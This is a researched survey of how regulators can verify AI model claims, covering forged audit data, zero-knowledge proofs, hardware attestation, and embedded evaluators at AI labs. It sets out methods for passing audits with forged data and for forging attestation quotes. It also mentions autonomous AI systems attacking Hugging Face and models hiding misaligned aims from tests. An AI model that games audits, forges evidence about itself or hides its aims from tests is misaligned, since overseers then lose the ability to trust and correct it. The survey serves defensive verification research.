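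To pass a fairness audit, the lender changes the labels. It labels the audit applications at random, so that men and women have roughly equal approval rates, and labels the near-copies by sex. The finished model approves men and women at similar rates in the audit but approves only one sex elsewhere. With 500 men and 500 women, coin tosses would keep the gap within five points about 89% of the time, and the lender can do better by approving equal numbers of each. Random decisions would fail an audit that also measured accuracy, but the lender could instead keep the correct decisions and change only as many as the fairness threshold requires.

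### How large the gap became

Luck and colleagues tested the accuracy attack on six standard datasets, including census, credit and criminal justice records, and the fairness attack on three. They kept 30% of each dataset as fresh data and used 1,000 records for the audit, or 500 for the smallest dataset. In most of the accuracy tests, they marked the near-copies with the wrong answer instead of always refusing, to make the model as inaccurate as possible.

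| Goal of the attack | Model and data | In the audit | On fresh data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low accuracy | Decision tree, one case | Over 99% correct | Under 30% correct |
| Unequal treatment | Decision tree, three datasets | Parity gap near 0 | Parity gap near 1 |
| Refusing people | Decision tree, employment records | Nearly 100% correct | Refuses almost everyone, about 60% correct |
| Low accuracy | Neural network, employment records | 88.8% correct | 69.8% correct |

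The third row shows the most realistic fraud, since a lender or insurer may profit from refusing people but rarely from random errors. The model was still right about 60% of the time because "no" was the correct answer for about 60% of the records.

The attack also worked on XGBoost, a popular method that combines hundreds of small trees, after Luck and colleagues added extra copies of the audit records to outweigh the near-copies. It was weaker on neural networks, which do not have to fit every training record exactly. The proof for decision trees does not cover neural networks either. Still, a regulator that required 85% accuracy on the employment records would have certified a network that was wrong about 30% of the time.

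Luck and colleagues say the attacks remain effective when the lender knows only a small part of the audit set. But in the main experiments, one setting controlled both how much of the audit set the lender used and how many other records it falsified, so the results do not show how much each contributed.

### Passing a statistical test with forged data

A regulator could ask the lender to prove that its training data resemble the audit set. One common tool is Welch's t-test, which compares two averages:

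t = (x̄ − ȳ) / √(v₁/n + v₂/m).

Here x̄ and ȳ are the averages in the two datasets, v₁ and v₂ are the variances, and n and m are the numbers of records. The denominator estimates how much the averages would differ by chance. If t is above about 2 or below about −2, the datasets probably come from populations with different averages.

Suppose half of the 1,000 audit applications deserve approval. Incomes average 50,000 in that half and 30,000 in the other. All 20,000 near-copies are marked as refused, but half resemble people who deserve approval. The average income of refused applicants in the forged data is therefore about 39,800 instead of 30,000, and the test flags the difference.

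The lender can fix this by including the audit set 300 times instead of once. The refused group then has 150,000 exact copies with an average income of 30,000 and 20,000 near-copies with an average of 40,000, so the overall average falls to about 31,200. If incomes in the refused half of the audit set have a standard deviation of 15,000, the test allows a difference of about 1,300, so the forged data pass. The extra copies do not weaken the attack, because the tree still has to separate the same approvals from the same refusals.

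Luck and colleagues proved that enough copies of the audit set will defeat Welch's test for every detail on the form. Their argument also applies to many other statistics, including standard deviations. In their experiments, neither Welch's test nor Levene's test, which compares variances, flagged the forged data, although either test should flag about 5% of honest datasets by chance. Checking proportions under secure computation has the same weakness, because the copies have the right proportions.

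The forged data matched the audit set too well. For age, one comparison gave an average t of 0.65 for honest data and 0.003 for forged data. A regulator might treat such a close match as suspicious, but the lender could make it less close by using fewer copies. The proof doesn't cover tests that count exact duplicates, which would expose this version of the attack unless the lender varied the copies slightly.

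### Copying a person to weaken their privacy

Another attack needs no audit set. It targets differential privacy, a guarantee that limits how much any one person's record can affect a model. The usual training method caps each record's influence at every step and adds enough random noise to hide that influence. In the Confidential-DPproof scheme, the lender proves in zero knowledge that it followed this method on data it had committed to.

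A lender can defeat the privacy guarantee by including someone's record ten times. The noise is large enough to hide one record, but ten copies can give that person up to ten times the influence. In the simplest definition of differential privacy, one record can change the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε, where ε is the privacy setting. With ε = 1, the limit is about 2.7 for one record but e¹⁰, or about 22,000, for ten copies. The proof remains valid because it covers only the training method, which treats the copies as ten different people. Luck and colleagues give the reasoning for this attack but report measurements only for accuracy and fairness.

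### Nine published schemes

Luck and colleagues reviewed nine schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable. They do not dispute the cryptography in any of them.

Confidential-DPproof is vulnerable to copied records. Confidential-PROFITT certifies that a decision tree is fair but assumes the lender committed to its training data honestly. P2NIA lets the company supply both the dataset for its own fairness audit and the model's answers. Three other schemes, including zkCNN and ezDPS, prove a model's accuracy on an audit set. Their designers suggest the set could be public, which would make the schemes vulnerable.

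The three resistant schemes either avoid a fixed audit set that the company knows in advance or do not rely on one alone. In a scheme by Kang and others, the customer commits to a test set and reveals it only after the company has committed to its model. Both sides pay a deposit, and the company loses its own if it cannot prove the accuracy it promised. FairProof issues a separate fairness certificate to each customer, but it guarantees nothing before the model is in use. OATH keeps checking real customers' queries, so it offers some protection even if the company chose the original audit set.

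### Commit, then sample, then prove

In Luck and colleagues' repair, the lender commits to its model before the regulator draws a fresh random audit set of applications. The lender then proves that the committed model passes on that set. It can still forge its training data, but it has to do so before the regulator draws the audit set. The existing accuracy proofs work in this protocol with little change.

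The regulator still sees only a sample, so it needs a margin for chance. Let t be the highest acceptable error rate and δ the margin. The regulator accepts the model if its error rate on n fresh applications is at most t + δ. The probability that this measured rate differs from the true one by δ or more is at most

2e^(−2nδ²).

With 10,000 applications and a margin of 0.02, this comes to 2e⁻⁸, or about 0.0007. If the limit is 5%, the regulator accepts a model that misjudges up to 700 of the 10,000. A lender with a true error rate of 5% or less then has less than a 0.1% chance of failing, and one with a true rate above 9% has less than a 0.1% chance of passing. Between 5% and 9%, the lender may pass or fail, so the certificate guarantees an error rate of at most 9%. Halving the margin takes four times as many applications.

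The formula holds for any error rate, so it gives a larger number of applications than necessary when the rate is low. For rates of 5% and 9%, a direct calculation shows that about 2,000 applications are enough to keep both risks below 0.1%. Using fewer applications reduces the computation needed for the proof.

Checking fairness takes more data because the regulator has to estimate two approval rates. With δ still at 0.02, the regulator needs about 10,400 applications from the smaller group alone to keep both risks below 0.1%. The guarantee is also looser. With a five-point limit, it only rules out gaps above 13 points.

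The main practical difficulty is getting fresh data. To measure a lender's accuracy, the regulator needs thousands of past loans with known outcomes that the lender has not seen. It cannot safely reuse them, because a lender that has seen an audit set can train its next model to pass. Luck and colleagues mention two alternatives: auditing customers' queries continuously, or using secure computation to hide the audit set even during the proof, much as oblivious audits hide which answers the auditor reads. The regulator should also limit retries, because a lender with a 0.1% chance of passing on each attempt has about a 63% chance of passing at least once in 1,000 attempts.

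Even a fresh random sample would probably miss a backdoor that only rare inputs trigger.

The repair does not extend easily to privacy. A regulator can test accuracy with its own data, but differential privacy concerns the data the lender trained on. Attacks that try to identify training records can measure privacy from outside, but they often take a lot of computation. Luck and colleagues suggest that each person could sign their own record with a personal key, and the lender could prove that no key appears twice. This would stop simple copying if someone prevented the lender from inventing people and keys. They leave an efficient design and a security proof to future work.

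### The cost of proving a whole training run

A proof of training cannot by itself rule out forged data, but it can show that the lender followed a required method or used data that someone else has authenticated. For neural networks, these proofs are very slow to produce. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) report in *zkLLMPoT* that a system called Kaizen needs 882 seconds to prove one training step of the image classifier VGG-11.

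Tan and colleagues' estimate of 118,671 hours follows from this figure. They consider 150 passes through 50,000 images in batches of 16, with the last five passes using a method that takes twice the work. That is equivalent to 484,375 ordinary steps, and proving them at 882 seconds each would take more than 13 years, even though VGG-11 has only about ten million weights.

Proofs are more practical for the models that lenders often use. In *ZKBoost*, Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues (2026) present a proof of training for XGBoost. XGBoost trains its trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it. But the finished model contains all the trees, so the prover can first calculate each tree's predictions and then prove that each was built correctly, working on many trees in parallel. For random forests, a simpler combination of trees, their system was three to six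 times as fast as the closest earlier one.

Melissaris and colleagues also found gaps in earlier proofs. Proof systems use whole numbers that wrap around after reaching a maximum, as a clock does after 12. A dishonest prover can push an intermediate result past the maximum so that a false comparison appears true. ZKBoost adds checks that every value stays within its permitted range.

None of this shows that the data are genuine. Melissaris and colleagues say that the lender needs additional proofs, for example that its records came from an approved source. As Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) explain in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, a system can prove that a program fetched a weather report from a particular website, but not that the report is correct. If a credit bureau signed every loan record, a lender could not invent near-copies, but it could still choose which signed records to use.

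### Directional sharpness

Tan and colleagues propose proving the quality of the finished model, and their proof takes only a few training steps. Their measure is based on sharpness, which is how much a model's error on its training data rises after a small change to its weights. Models that work well on new data tend to be flat, meaning that small weight changes barely affect this error.

Older measures usually test one change, averaged over the whole dataset. This can hide problems if different records pull the weights in opposite directions. For example, if two records pull a weight by 3 and −3, the average is zero, although the model is sensitive to both. Directional sharpness instead uses small random batches, often of eight or 16 records. The program measures the sharpness s and the error L on one batch, moves the weights a little with a method designed to find flat models, and repeats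 this five or ten times with new batches. The score is the standard deviation of

log(s² / L)

over these steps. A low score means that the model remains stable as the weights move.

On 1,152 image classifiers, the score predicted the difference between training and test error better than older measures did. Its rank correlation was about 0.7, compared with 0.58 for the best older measure. Tan and colleagues also compared five pairs of models, each with one sound and one faulty model that had the same accuracy on the test a verifier would normally use. The faulty models scored about 3.5 to 16 times as high as the sound ones. The largest difference was for a model given a backdoor by altering 1% of its training images. On an older sharpness measure, the two models' scores differed by a factor of less than two in every pair.

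Proving the score in zero knowledge takes far less work than proving the training run. Both columns below are estimates based on Kaizen's published performance figures.

| Model | Proof of directional sharpness | Proof of the training run |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 24 minutes | 26,016 hours |
| AlexNet | 55 minutes | 63,830 hours |
| VGG-11 | 89 minutes | 118,671 hours |

The saving comes mostly from proving the equivalent of ten training steps instead of 484,375. The regulator gets weaker evidence as a result, because a low score correlates with good performance on new data but does not guarantee it. The regulator also has to set a threshold for each task using models of known quality.

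The score can also be trusted only if the training data used to calculate it is authentic. Tan and colleagues assume that it is, and earlier proofs of training rely on the same assumption. A lender free to choose the data could look for records that make a bad model appear stable. This attack is plausible because sharpness depends on a model's gradients, and earlier forgers altered images until those gradients almost vanished. However, changing the gradients would not necessarily lower this particular score. A fresh audit set avoids the problem because the regulator supplies the data.

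### Certifying a language model

Liang and colleagues apply the commit, sample and prove sequence to language models. The regulator and the developer first agree on a measure, usually the model's loss, and the regulator sets an acceptable range. The regulator chooses the test texts only after the developer has committed to the weights. The developer then proves the committed model's score on those texts. The regulator can also compare losses on texts about two groups, or check whether the loss on a private document is suspiciously low, which might mean the model memorised it.

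For models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion weights and a text of 512 tokens, Liang and colleagues estimate that a proof takes 41 to 59 seconds on a professional graphics card. For a model with 13 billion weights, the estimate is 131 seconds. The regulator can check a proof in less than half a second. The developer also has to commit to each model once, which takes another two to three and a half minutes for the smaller models. Liang and colleagues got these figures by adding up separate measurements of the model's main operations on made-up numbers, and did not time a complete proof for a real model.

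The method, called a proof of training, does not prove any of the training steps, so its cost does not depend on how long training took. Like PAC verification, it measures only performance, so it cannot show which data the developer used.

Their soundness theorem covers only the score on the chosen texts. To draw conclusions about other texts, the regulator has to choose the sample at random and allow a margin of error, as Luck and colleagues do. That could take many proofs. Testing a model on 10,000 questions, with a separate 50-second proof for each, would take the developer almost six days on one graphics card.

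The proof also applies to a copy of the model that uses whole numbers, so the certificate covers the model customers use only if the developer serves that copy.

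## Attestation by secure hardware that the prover owns

A lender would need years of computing to prove in zero knowledge how it trained even a small image classifier. Protected hardware avoids almost all of that work. The lender trains or tests its model at close to normal speed inside a trusted execution environment, and the chip signs a statement of what it ran. The regulator has to trust the chip, which may sit in a building the lender controls.

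### How remote attestation works

Remote attestation lets a verifier check from a distance which program a protected chip has loaded. For example, a regulator that wants a lender to run its program for testing loan models could check that the lender's chip has loaded that program.

1. The regulator computes a hash of the program, then sends the lender the program and a new random number, the challenge.
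2. The lender loads the program into the protected area. The chip hashes what it loads, and the result is the measurement.
3. The program tests the model and gives the chip a short summary to sign. The summary contains the challenge, the score, and hashes of the model and the test data.
4. The chip signs the measurement and the summary with a key that its owner is not supposed to be able to read. Engineers call the signed report a quote.
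5. The regulator checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates. It also checks that the measurement matches its own hash and that the challenge is the one it sent, so the lender cannot reuse an old quote.

The measurement no longer matches if the lender changes even one instruction in the program, and the signature check fails if the lender changes the score on the way to the regulator. The quote also gives the version of the protected system and shows whether it is in debug mode, which would let the owner look inside.

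On Intel's current servers, signing takes two stages. The processor first marks the report with a code that only the same machine can check. An Intel program called the quoting enclave then checks the code and adds a signature that anyone can verify. The signing keys must stay secret, because anyone who has them can sign any report.

### From programs to claims about models

Companies already publish model cards and datasheets, short documents that describe a model's accuracy or the make-up of its training data, but readers have to take them on trust. Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues (2024), in *LAMINATOR*, use attestation to back up such statements, instead of inferring facts about the data from a model's weights. Their system, Laminator, runs each calculation inside Intel SGX, which protects a single program, and the chip signs the result along with hashes of the inputs and outputs. A lender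 could collect a chain of quotes like this:

| Calculation | What the quote ties together |
|---|---|
| Counting | Dataset D and its share of women, 50% |
| Training | Dataset D, the training settings and model M |
| Testing | Model M, a test set and an accuracy of 91% |
| Deciding on a loan | Model M, one application and the decision |

The first two quotes both contain the hash of D, so the lender cannot count one dataset and train on another, which a cryptographic count alone would allow. The hash of M ties the model to its test score and to each customer's decision. The lender reveals neither its data nor its weights, and any number of verifiers can check the same quotes. Calculation cannot establish some facts, such as where the data came from, so Laminator relies on certificates for these from outside organisations that the verifier trusts.

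Laminator keeps every calculation inside one protected area on an ordinary processor. That is impractical for large language models, which need graphics cards and use datasets too big for protected memory. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, January 2026) describes a system for these models. Three of Laminator's four designers worked on it. The prototype combines an Nvidia H100 graphics card, which has its own protected mode, with Intel TDX, which protects a whole virtual machine (a simulated computer with its own operating system).

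The training data stay on an ordinary disk that the lender controls. If the program hashed the dataset only once, at the start, the lender could swap records afterwards. PAL\*M therefore hashes each record when the training program reads it. Training programs usually read records in random order, though, and an ordinary hash of the whole sequence would come out differently each time. PAL\*M instead turns each record dᵢ and its position i into a large number h(dᵢ, i), multiplies these numbers and keeps the remainder after dividing by a prime q:

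h(d₁, 1) × h(d₂, 2) × … × h(dₙ, n) mod q.

Say three records give 12, 35 and 60, and the prime is 101. Their product leaves a remainder of 51 in whatever order the program reads them. If the lender replaces the second record with one that gives 36, the remainder is 64. The real prime has about 617 digits, so it is infeasible to find substitutes that leave the same remainder. Including each record's position stops the lender from supplying record 7 when the program asks for record 3. The product does not show the order in which the program drew the records, so the verifier relies on the measured program for that.

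Most of the calculation happens on the graphics card, which the processor's measurement does not cover. The card therefore signs a separate statement about its firmware and settings, which PAL\*M includes in its evidence. The card and the virtual machine also set up shared encryption keys at the start, so that the lender cannot interfere with the traffic between them. If the lender attaches an ordinary card, the verifier notices that the statement is missing.

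Chantasantitam and colleagues report an overhead of less than 11% of the total time for common operations, although two of their results are 11.2% and 11.4%. The table instead shows the extra time relative to the same job without PAL\*M, with the data left on disk.

| Task | Without PAL\*M | With PAL\*M | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B | 258 minutes | 262 minutes | 1% |
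| Training GPT-2 | 401 minutes | 425 minutes | 6% |
| Testing Llama-3.1-8B on a general-knowledge benchmark | 7.8 minutes | 8.8 minutes | 13% |
| A chat of 50 prompts with Llama-3.1-8B | 227 seconds | 256 seconds | 13% |
| Calculating statistics for a text dataset | 332 minutes | 577 minutes | 74% |
| Attesting a single prompt to Llama-3.1-8B | 15 seconds | 43 seconds | 198% |

Hashing a record takes about 2.5 milliseconds, whatever the task. That hardly matters in training, which takes 43 milliseconds per record, but it adds a lot to a simple count. The lender only has to do the count once per dataset. In the last row, most of the extra time is spent hashing the model, and a longer chat spreads that time over many prompts. All these figures compare PAL\*M with a machine already running in protected mode, so they leave out the overhead of the protection itself.

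Chantasantitam and colleagues also checked the protocol with the Tamarin Prover, a program that searches for ways an attacker could break a protocol by intercepting, altering or replaying messages. The check confirmed that such an attacker could not get a false quote accepted. It assumes that the hardware's protection holds and treats the processor and graphics card as one trusted unit, so it doesn't cover an attempt to reassign the card.

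### The owner has the chip to itself

PAL\*M's threat model lets the lender control the operating system, the disk and the network. It excludes physical attacks, such as putting a device between the processor and its memory or swapping graphics cards.

Chip makers don't design their server protections to stop physical attacks, because the protections are meant for cloud computing. A cloud customer wants to keep its data from the provider's software and from other customers, and relies on the provider for physical security. In an audit, the party responsible for physical security may be the one under suspicion. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in blockchain networks that let anyone's machine join if its attestation passes.

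Chuang and colleagues first disclosed their attack in October 2025. A server encrypts what it writes to memory, but the same value at the same address always encrypts to the same result, so someone watching the traffic can use the repetitions to work out secrets. Chuang and colleagues spent less than $1,000 on equipment, mostly on second-hand parts, whereas an earlier study had put the cost at about $170,000. They attacked an Intel server with a fully up-to-date security status and extracted a key that certifies other attestation keys. They could then sign any report they liked, on any machine. According to the forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, one forged report contained nonsensical measurements and still passed at Intel's highest trust level.

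They also presented an attestation from a graphics card in another computer as their own, which let them pass Nvidia's check while running work on an unprotected card. A lender with such a key could defeat PAL\*M without training anything. It could make up whatever hashes and scores the regulator wanted to see and sign them, as often as it liked.

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) describes an attack that changes memory rather than only watching it. A device with parts costing $159 makes the memory discard selected writes, so the processor reads old data as if they were new. The old data decrypt correctly, and the processor cannot detect that they are out of date. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) describes this as the first such attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date Intel TDX system.

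De Meulemeester and colleagues forged evidence by starting a virtual machine with their own software and replacing its measurement with that of a trusted virtual machine. The chip then signed a valid report containing the false measurement. The forgery also works in Intel's optional mode with stronger memory protection. The attacker needs control of the server's software and brief physical access to install the device, and a lender that keeps its own server has both.

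A third attack, Mior, became widely known in November 2026 and affects SEV-SNP, AMD's equivalent of TDX. XCA's *Mior* (2026) calls it software-only because nobody has to touch the memory wiring. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) explains that the attacker must control the hypervisor (the program that runs the virtual machines) and the server's start-up software, and needs an add-on device such as a graphics card. The attack interferes with SEV-SNP's start-up, which leaves some of its memory protections off. The researchers then copied a harmless virtual machine's measurement into a malicious one, so the malicious machine's signed reports described the harmless software. In a separate test, they could read and change a protected machine's memory in all 1,000 attempts.

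The researchers who tested Mior on one recent AMD processor consider two older generations potentially affected. PAL\*M's prototype uses Intel hardware, but its designers say it would also work on AMD's SEV-SNP. A lender could use Mior against it there.

### Genuine evidence from another machine

A provider may be able to use another machine's genuine attestation instead of forging one. Customers often check a quote while setting up an encrypted connection, through a protocol called attested TLS. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar showing that an attacker can redirect such a connection, so that the customer checks a genuine protected machine but encrypts its data for a different one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the evidence to the connection, and none prevented this.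 Meta's Private Processing system for WhatsApp is among the affected products.

A lender could exploit this by using one machine with the certified model to pass the checks and another to serve customers. PAL\*M's quotes for individual replies protect better against this switch because they contain hashes of the request, the model and the reply. A quote from the certified machine would not match a decision that a different model produced. But customers would have to ask for these quotes, and the machine in the middle could still read what they sent.

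### Which flaws the manufacturers repair

Intel and AMD treat physical attacks differently from software attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeated the company's position that physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announced no plans for a fix, for the same reason. Intel has also indicated that no update can change how its current processors encrypt memory, so Chuang and colleagues expect such attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future. De Meulemeester and colleagues told both companies about DDRop before publishing it, but the attack exploits the lack of a check in their designs.

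Some flaws that allow physical attacks can be fixed. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes a flaw that could let someone with physical access run their own code on the chip's security processor. AMD considered the flaw outside its threat model but released fixes for some of its server processors in December 2025.

Mior falls within AMD's threat model, which assumes that an attacker may control the start-up software. AMD lists a firmware fix dated 12 August 2026 and planned to give the wider platform update in December to server makers, who pass it on to their customers. A lender that wants to cheat has no reason to install the update, so the regulator has to refuse quotes from machines with older firmware.

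Intel also keeps repairing the TDX module, the trusted software that isolates the virtual machines. PAL\*M's security argument depends on this module working correctly. Windows Report's *Intel TDX Gets Major Security Upgrade Following Google Collaboration* describes a review in which Google found five vulnerabilities and 35 other weaknesses or possible improvements. Intel fixed all five vulnerabilities, but in August 2026 it released firmware updates for further flaws in the module, with a severity rating of "high" (Intel, 2026).

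A working group of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which sets internet standards, is addressing the relay weakness by building formal verification into its work on attested connections.

### Taking the machine away from the prover

If the lender cannot be trusted alone with the machine, a cloud company with no interest in the result could hold it. The regulator would be a worse choice because its staff would then be alone with a machine containing the lender's weights, and attacks on protected memory can expose secrets as well as forge evidence. With a cloud company holding the machine, the lender would have to recruit someone who can reach the server in order to cheat. De Meulemeester and colleagues list several parties who could install their device, including technicians, contractors, anyone who handles the parts in transit, and governments that can compel access.

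A neutral host is harder to find for the largest AI developers. Google, for example, develops its own models and runs its own cloud. States that want to monitor a treaty through each other's chips would have the same difficulty.

The verifier also needs to know where the machine is. Since TEE.fail, several blockchain projects have been introducing checks that a machine is in a known data centre, or lists of individual processors known to be in secure places. Such a list limits the damage from a stolen key, because a key from an unlisted processor is useless. But a key extracted before a listed processor reached the secure building would still work, so the list is reliable only if each processor has been guarded since it left the factory.

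If the lender has to keep the machine, the regulator could seal it in a case that shows whether anyone has opened it. The case would have to enclose the memory as well as the processor, because TEE.fail and DDRop operate on the connection between them. *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips* (Amir, 2026) reports that AMD is building protection against physical attack into the back of the silicon, apparently for its Versal Gen 2 line rather than its server processors, but protection inside a chip would not cover that connection. A sealed case would not stop Mior, which the lender can carry out from the keyboard once a suitable card is installed.

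Seals help only if inspectors check them, but inspectors also need seals because they may otherwise arrive too late to detect an attack. Suppose inspectors visit on ten random days a year and always recognise a foreign device. They have about a 58% chance of catching a device that the lender needs in place for 30 days, but only about a 3% chance if the lender needs one day to extract a key. The lender can then remove the device and keep signing false quotes, leaving nothing for inspectors to find. An intact seal would rule out such an attack, provided the regulator applied it before the lender was ever alone with the machine.

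Better memory encryption would remove the weakness itself. New processors would need encryption that makes the same value look different each time, to stop TEE.fail, and a check that data are current, to stop DDRop. Chuang and colleagues point out that an earlier version of SGX for personal computers had such encryption but protected at most 512 megabytes of memory. Intel accepted weaker encryption on servers to protect up to a terabyte. Chuang and colleagues say that using the stronger encryption with that much memory needs more research. Servers already in use would have to be replaced.

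Until then, a quote from a machine in the lender's sole possession shows that the lender either told the truth or was willing to spend about $1,000 on fraud. That may be enough for a customer choosing between honest suppliers who sometimes make mistakes, but it is weak evidence when the company being checked could lose a licence worth millions.

### What a genuine signature covers

Even with perfect hardware, an attestation quote covers only what the program measured. If a lender fabricates near-copies of the audit applications, as Luck and colleagues did, and trains its model on them, PAL\*M will correctly certify that the lender used that dataset for training.

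The verifier also has to understand the program whose measurement it accepts. Laminator uses Gramine to run ordinary software inside SGX. Gramine sorts files into "trusted" files, which it checks against stored hashes, and "allowed" files, which the program can read without any check. If the approved set-up lists the test data file as allowed and the program does not hash it, the lender can replace the file without changing the measurement.

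A quote also doesn't show how many other quotes the lender obtained. A lender could train 50 models, have each one tested and send the regulator only the best result. Every signature would be genuine, but luck may explain much of the best of 50 scores on the same test set. The commit, sample and prove sequence would prevent this, and PAL\*M allows that sequence because whoever requests a test can supply the data.

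Attestation could help against undetectable backdoors hidden in the random numbers that a company uses to set up a model. If the measured program generated those numbers inside the protected area and accepted none from the company, the company could not choose them. This works only if the quotes cover training from the start. A quote for fine-tuning identifies the earlier model by its hash, and if that model already contained a backdoor, the fine-tuned one may contain it too.

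## Outside evaluators inside AI companies

A lender can train 50 models and report only the best, and a chip that signs one result at a time won't reveal the other 49. An outsider who reads internal documents and questions the staff is more likely to find them. In late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting such outsiders in. These audits are cooperative and don't use cryptography. The evidence comes from the company's own systems and employees, and the company decides how much of it the evaluators see.

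In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks (quoted in Gyges, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar promise that month. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), he did so after details emerged of an attack by OpenAI's autonomous systems on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

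### Who sees what

Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had started giving this access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment and a workspace. Anthropic's other evaluators, including the consultancy Accenture, get less access and narrower rights to publish.

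A month later, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had reached agreements with four organisations, each with its own subject and limits.

| Evaluator | Subject | Access | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks from Anthropic's models | Employee-like, for six people | Anthropic can require narrow redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert human control | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records | Free discussion only with pre-approved employees |
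| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Samples of checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records | One training run |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI's own tests of its models' behaviour | Six weeks with a handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts | No publication about models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The inner workings of models in training | Model internals | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers |

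The evaluators have some freedom within these limits. METR, for example, will choose its own priorities within the training run at OpenAI. But OpenAI sets the limits. The nonprofit research lab Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not "employee-like", that OpenAI must approve its staff, and that OpenAI can refuse its requests for more access.

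Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, made the same complaint to NPR about the whole programme. None of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack. If an employee not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

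### Reporting what is missing

An evaluator may learn something important and be unable to publish it. Both companies can remove confidential information from the reports, and OpenAI can also ask to delay publication. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI wants time to fix problems before anyone publishes them.

The evaluators negotiated the right to tell readers about these gaps. METR can disclose that Anthropic redacted something and whether a finding depended heavily on it. Transluce will list its requests for access and OpenAI's answers. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes Apollo's terms, which prevent OpenAI from requesting a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls such rights "meta-transparency" and treats them as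 essential to the agreement.

Before Apollo can publish something it learned from an employee in conversation, it must either establish the fact independently or get an attestation from OpenAI, which here means a formal statement by the company rather than a chip's signature. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so. This rule lets OpenAI keep an embarrassing remark out of a report, but it also forces the company to confirm the remark, publicly refuse to, or issue a false statement.

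Transluce faces a stricter limit. It will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, including the model's raw written reasoning, but it cannot publish any results about that model, even if the worst behaviour appears there. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which oversees the company, will receive the complete findings.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Published reviews show how much an outsider can conclude from a company's evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) was low. The first of its eight claims is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Others are that the misalignment Anthropic knows about will do little harm, that severe misalignment affecting everything a model does is very unlikely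 to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe if a less pervasive kind had gone unnoticed.

Anthropic gives four arguments that it has not missed severe, pervasive misalignment, based on its experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the training of these particular models, and tests of their behavior. Each argument alone supports only the conclusion that such a miss is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely", but together they are meant to show that it is "very unlikely". This requires the arguments to be reasonably independent, and they may not be, since a model that could hide its aims from one of Anthropic's tests might hide them from the others too.

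Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, under an agreement that predated the embedded access. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but it made no redactions. METR changed none of its conclusions during Anthropic's review of the text.

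METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. This agreement is short-lived because each new model weakens the argument from limited capabilities. Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the methods would have detected a higher risk. In the language of proofs, the review offers little soundness, because a dangerous model might have received the same verdict.

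The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. These examples led METR to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Whatever the reason for the omission, it made the public version more reassuring. Readers know this only because METR saw both versions and was able to say so.

Auditing AI companies is difficult partly because "the risk is low" has no agreed measurement, so two honest experts could read the same internal report and disagree. A regulator can, by contrast, test whether a lender misjudges at most 5% of applicants. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that talk of auditing is premature because companies rarely make claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify or falsify.

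### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR had far more access when it studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI.

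They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. They guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration.

According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, though METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Much of the evidence it saw had several plausible interpretations, so another expert with the same access might have reached a different estimate.

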